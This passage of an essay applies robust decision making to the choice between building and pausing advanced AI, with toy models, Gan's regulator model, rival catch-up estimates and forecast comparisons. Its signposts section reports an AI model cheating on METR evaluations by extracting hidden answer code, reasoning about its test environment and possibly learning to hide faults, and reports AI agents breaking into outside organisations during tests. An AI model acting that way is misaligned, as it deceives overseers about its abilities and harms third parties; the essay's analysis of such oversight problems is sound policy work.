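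The author calls the proposal very rough and preliminary, and names three drawbacks: models simplify a complicated world, the results may overwhelm policymakers, and searches with a slow model can take weeks or even years. A reader of an earlier article of his objected that when people's values conflict, some values will have to lose out, so one might as well combine them into a single score. An RDM analyst would answer that the parties should at least see which values lose before they decide.

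The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project takes a rival approach, mapping the hypotheses in the debate about AI. Its longer-term plan was to attach probabilities from experts and calculate the chance of a given catastrophe. Users could replace the experts' estimates with their own, so the approach may be closer to robust decision making than it sounds. The main difference is when the parties discuss probabilities.

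A more recent proposal is for software, or a consultancy, that would help AI policy think tanks stress-test their plans. Its example is a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might block chip exports, block the supplies that chipmakers need, or invade. The factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left idle. Combining these possibilities with only eight yes-or-no questions about what other governments have done to prepare gives 3 × 4 × 2⁸, or 3,072, futures. That is too many for a group to write as stories, but a computer could easily handle them. Writing the rules would be harder, such as the rule for when the Dutch government would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

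The second author's doubts are mostly practical. Think tanks may not have the time or staff to use the system, and he advises anyone who takes up the idea to check this first. If several organisations build on the same base model, their plans may all fail in the same way. AI companies could also run a public version to predict what the think tanks will do and reach the important officials first.

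Secrecy is also a problem for adaptive plans. Governments and companies have reasons to hide their progress, so a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. The think tank would then have to prepare for many events that never happen, which is expensive for a small organisation.

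## A small analysis of building or pausing advanced AI, and its limits

Much of the debate about AI policy is over whether developers should keep building more capable systems or pause. A toy model of that choice can show what RDM would add before anyone pays for a serious study. The model's numbers are invented, and it leaves out most of what makes the real choice hard.

### Two strategies and two unknowns

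The model assumes that people avoid a catastrophe if they finish enough safety work in time. It has two uncertain inputs, and each runs from 0 to 20 years:

- d, the safety work required, in years of research at the normal pace;
- h, the time a pause would hold before countries or companies outside it caught up.

If developers build at full speed, they have 3 years for safety work, so building fails when the years of work needed, d, is above 3. If they pause, they have h years, but the work goes at half speed because researchers have no newer systems to study, so pausing fails when d is above h/2. For example, if safety takes 4 years of work and a pause would hold for 10, pausing succeeds and building fails.

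The table shows what happens when the analyst samples both inputs evenly, and again when she limits h to between 0 and 8 years.

| Result | h from 0 to 20 | h from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both strategies succeed | 13% | 9% |
| Only building succeeds | 2% | 6% |
| Only pausing succeeds | 12% | 1% |
| Neither succeeds | 73% | 84% |
| Total for building | 15% | 15% |
| Total for pausing | 25% | 10% |

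Pausing does better with the wide range and building does better with the narrow one, although the analyst has only moved a limit and has learned nothing new about AI. This is another effect of the hidden prior.

A pause does better under the same condition in both columns. Building allows 3 years of work and pausing allows h/2, so a pause can do better only if it holds for more than 6 years. Even then, it changes the outcome only if d lies between 3 and h/2. For example, a ten-year pause helps if safety takes 4 years of work but makes no difference if it takes 2 or 12.

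Regret does not distinguish between the strategies in the largest group of futures, where neither succeeds. The best available result there is a catastrophe, so both strategies have zero regret. Yet if d is 15 and h is 20, building leads to catastrophe in year 3 and pausing leads to it in year 20, and most people would want the extra 17 years. The analyst could capture this difference by also measuring the date of the catastrophe. The size of the group also suggests that two levers are too few. When d is above 10, even the longest pause fails, and the parties would need another strategy, such as a pause in which safety work goes faster.

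### What an optimist and a pessimist need to settle

People often argue about pausing by arguing about how dangerous AI is. In the toy model, they can sometimes skip that argument. Two imaginary officials hold these beliefs about how much safety work it will take:

| Safety work required | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | 80% | 5% |
| 2 to 3 years | 5% | 2% |
| 3 to 5 years | 10% | 4% |
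| More than 5 years | 5% | 89% |

The optimist gives building an 85 per cent chance of success and the pessimist gives it 7 per cent. Suppose both think a pause would last either ten years or four. A ten-year pause allows five years of work, which raises the optimist's chance of success by 10 percentage points and the pessimist's by 4. A four-year pause allows two years of work, which lowers the optimist's chance by 5 points and the pessimist's by 2. Each should therefore favour a pause if they think it has more than a one in three chance of lasting ten years.

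The two officials get the same break-even odds because each thinks 3 to 5 years of work is twice as likely as 2 to 3 years. Officials who disagreed about that ratio would get different odds. But the overall level of danger doesn't affect the odds, so the two could stop arguing about it and try to find out how long a pause would last.

They should also find out how fast safety work would go during the pause. If building leaves T years for safety work, and that work runs at s times its normal speed during a pause, the pause has to hold for more than T/s years to do better than building. In the toy model, that is 3/0.5, or 6 years.

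The half is a guess, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a reason to look at it closely. Gan, an economist, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger systems and safety research, which normally gets 5 per cent. If safety research gets a share c, its speed relative to normal is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(c / 5%).

If a pause sends all the computing power to customers, c is zero and safety research runs at half speed, as in the toy model. If the company instead gives safety researchers the 50 per cent of computing power it had been using to build stronger systems, c is 55 per cent and the speed is 2.16. The pause then has to hold for 1.4 years instead of 6. A study should therefore treat these as two strategies, and a legislator could write the difference into a rule. The formula is Gan's assumption, since nobody has measured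 whether safety research responds to computing power in this way.

### No model that anyone has checked

Water planners can compare their models with a century of river flows, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Gan's model is the closest thing so far to a serious version of this toy analysis.

In that model, a regulator makes two promises. One is to keep the monthly chance of losing control of AI below a cap, about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The other is that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. The model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan works out how productive safety research has to be for the regulator to keep both promises:

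1. Without protection, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous each month as the cap allows. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If all the computing power goes to safety research, and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The promises allow 18 + 12 = 30 months.
4. Since 17.2/30 is 0.57, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

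RDM analysts look for such failure conditions, and Gan found one with algebra instead of thousands of runs. Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its normal development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can develop at the normal pace with an eighth of that power and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe at the 69 per cent level is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in Gan's full-speed scenario, but customers get no service for 30 months.

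The research productivity that Gan assumes rests on two guesses by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if AI development proceeds at full speed, and at about 40 per cent if outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan treats the assessors' regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research must be for the pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. But the AI Futures Project gave those figures only "for the sake of example", and Gan acknowledges that the scenario's magnitudes are "judgments, not estimates".

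The choice of equations matters as much as the inputs. In the toy model, safety work ends when the outsiders catch up. The AI Futures Project expects that American companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them. If the companies that paused still had their 3 years at that point, a pause would allow h/2 + 3 years of work and would never do worse than building. The six-year condition holds for any range of h, but not after this change to the model.

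Computing power raises a similar problem because it keeps growing during a pause, so a company that resumes can advance faster than before. In Gan's model this makes people safer, because part of the danger builds up with each month that a powerful system is in use, and a faster company spends fewer months at each stage. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The AI Futures Project, however, worries about a dangerously fast advance once an agreement to pause breaks down. Gan assumes that the danger of each advance does not depend on its speed, and notes that catching up could add risk if faster advances are disproportionately dangerous. An RDM analyst could run the model under both assumptions, as climate analysts run several climate models, but would have no observations to rule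 either out.

### Rivals who react

The length of a pause depends on the strategy, because rivals can see the strategy and respond, whereas the Colorado's flow does not depend on which operating plan the Bureau of Reclamation chooses. This makes h only partly an X in the XLRM table.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and that a halt would cut off both.

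If a rival is g months behind and a share b of its progress comes from the leader, it needs roughly g/(1 − b) months to catch up after the leader stops. A rival that is six months behind and gets half its progress from the leader would need about 12 months, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate.

| Gap when the pause starts | Nothing borrowed | Half borrowed | Three-quarters borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
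| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

None of these pauses lasts the 72 months needed in the toy model when safety work goes at half speed. Three of them last longer than the 17 months needed when the company moves its research computing to safety. So, at least in this model, a country that pauses alone and leaves safety research at half speed probably does worse than if it builds. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades, which would change this result.

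The formula assumes that the rival carries on as before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had closed in faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. A rival that saw a chance to take the lead might spend more. It might also join the pause, which the AI Futures Project considers possible because China has its own reasons to want safe development. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists other reactions. Work might move to less cooperative states or into secret programmes, or a national security exemption might push it into the military.

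Analysts could handle this by simulating the rival as an agent with its own rules and varying those rules across the ensemble. Root's games between the United States and China would be one source of rules. The harder problem is that rivals can read the study. If a government announces that it will resume building when its lead falls below three months, a rival has a reason to hide how close it is.

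### One failure, and the cost of delay

A water agency that misses a trigger can buy expensive water and adjust its plan for next time. If an AI catastrophe is permanent, nobody can adjust the plan afterwards, so an adaptive strategy has to act on warnings that come before any failure.

Permanence also makes the performance threshold hard to set. The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 per cent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 40 per cent, even though the strategy passed the test every month. The AI Futures Project calls the cap enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Gan suggests that a limit on the total risk over the whole period would bound the chance of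 catastrophe directly.

A pause also delays whatever good advanced AI would do. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below 97 per cent.

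That cut-off compares launching now with never launching. It ignores future generations and most people's reluctance to risk their lives for a chance at a longer one. Bostrom's later models allow for waiting and for some risk aversion. In many of them, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest at that point because researchers can study the real system. The toy model has only an early pause, before researchers have such a system, so it would miss this strategy.

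The two officials disagree again once the toy model includes the deaths that occur during a delay. Suppose they count how many of the people alive today will live to see AI arrive safely. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of these people die each year. A successful ten-year pause postpones the arrival from year 3 to year 10, and about 5 per cent die in between. The optimist's break-even chance that the pause holds for ten years then rises from 33 to 53 per cent, but the pessimist's rises only to 37. The optimist expects AI to go well even without a pause, so for her the main effect of delay is that more people die before AI arrives.

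If the officials cared mainly about future generations, the 5 per cent loss would hardly matter to them. Disagreement over how to value outcomes is one of the three sources of deep uncertainty, and here it could lead people to different choices even if they all agreed on d and h.

### Forecasts that disagree

The toy model assumes that building at full speed always leaves 3 years. A real study would have to vary this figure, and published forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers it cites, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s, while some company leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Members of the AI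 Futures Project give medians between 2027 and 2030 for an earlier, related milestone, AI that can fully automate software engineering.

The toy model's result depends on which of these forecasts is used. If building leaves 1 year, a pause at half speed has to hold for more than 2 years to do better. If it leaves 20 years, building never fails, because d is never above 20. The forecasts also change quickly. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken a year before, so an ensemble built on the older survey would have needed new ranges almost at once.

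Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different definitions of AGI. The same survey's estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116, and rewording a question can move the answer by ten to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Few of the forecasts can be checked yet, so nobody can tell whose methods are reliable.

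Experts disagree about the danger too. Gan's scenario uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but Gan also cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the chance at full speed is 10 per cent, with the regulator's cap and everything else unchanged, the final system is about four times as dangerous as the cap allows, not 57 times. Keeping both promises then becomes possible if safety research is at least about 21 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Gan instead lowers the cap in step with the danger, which leaves the 57 per cent unchanged. Both calculations are correct, but a regulator deciding whether the promises are realistic would draw opposite conclusions from them.

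### Signposts for AI

Since nobody can settle these questions beforehand, an adaptive strategy looks attractive. Sarma and colleagues recommend plans with explicit triggers. They suggest, for example, that planners who have assumed AGI is far off reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI has largely automated more than half of AI research.

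The first of these triggers resembles an existing measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the working time of a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

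| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Has it reached several weeks of work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Possibly |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work. The estimate exceeds the trigger by weeks if cheating counts as success, but even the top of its interval falls short if cheating counts as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the interval for that estimate runs from under two days of work to more than five years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 once they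 put on boots.

METR decided that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That was reasonable, but a trigger is supposed to make such judgments unnecessary at the time of the decision. A government that had tied a pause to the time horizon would have had to argue about scoring rules while developers kept working.

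The parties also have to trust a signpost. METR tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It also warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

Signs of bad behaviour are even harder to interpret than signs of capability. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. If a safe model and a deceptive one would both show few faults, seeing few faults does not help tell them apart. A planner therefore cannot use the number of observed faults as a trigger, because a fall could be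 either good or bad.

In Bostrom's model of safety tests, even honest tests can provide weak evidence. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance passes 90 per cent of the time. Their chances of passing three tests in a row are 51 per cent and 73 per cent, so three passes barely distinguish them. Real tests may be less informative, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment.

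The remaining difficulty is speed. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. If governments need six months to arrange a pause and want it in place by month 15, the trigger has to go off by month 9, when capability has covered only about 18 per cent of the distance by Gan's formula. The Inland Empire agency's method of checking a five-year average every five years would not work here, because the whole scenario lasts only 18 months.

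Events can serve as signposts when measurements fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

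These pauses show that companies can change course within weeks, faster than most governments could act. They provide little evidence about h, since two weeks is about a fifteenth of the average Chinese lag and no rival had time to catch up. Incidents work as signposts only if a failure that people can detect and survive comes before one that they can't. OpenAI took a week from the start of the attack to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then.

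### Whether to use the method anyway

Governments and companies will decide whether to build or pause with or without a study. An official who opposes a pause because China would take the lead is assuming a value for h, and one who supports a pause is assuming something about safety research. Writing these assumptions down lets other people challenge them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that sound management of AI risk requires explicit models that combine scenarios with estimates, and that such models are underused. Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimising for one date. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

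In the toy model, a pause's value depends heavily on where the computing power goes, and a pause holds longer when borrowed progress is cut off. The second result suggests that protecting models and algorithms from theft could help under either strategy. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead. An RDM study could estimate how much such security would cost and test when it would fail. It could also include strategies that the toy model leaves out, such as Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan.

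The argument against a study is that it would make guesses look like findings. The toy model's six-year pause comes from two invented numbers, the 3 years that building leaves for safety work and the half speed of that work during a pause. If building leaves between 1 and 5 years, and safety work in a pause goes at between 0.5 and 2.16 times its normal speed, the required pause ranges from under six months to ten years. Simulating a hundred thousand futures would not narrow that range, because every run would use the same guesses, but it would make the study look more authoritative to a minister who reads only the summary.

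Advocates could also quote only the results that suit them. Someone opposed to pausing could cite the result with h limited to 8 years, where building wins by 15 per cent to 10, and someone in favour could cite 25 per cent to 15. Gan's 57 per cent could likewise be quoted without the two example figures behind it. Studies of rivers are quoted selectively too, but the parties can check the flow records, whereas much of the relevant data on AI belongs to companies with a stake in the answer.

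The risk of false precision is a strong reason to leave out the percentages, but a weaker reason to leave out the conditions, as long as the analysts print each condition beside the assumptions that produce it. For the toy model, they would report "longer than T/s years" and the disputed ranges for T and s, with "six years" only as an example. It also helps if opponents can change the assumptions themselves. Gan has put the model on a web page where readers can run it, but a study for a government would also need to let sceptics change the equations.
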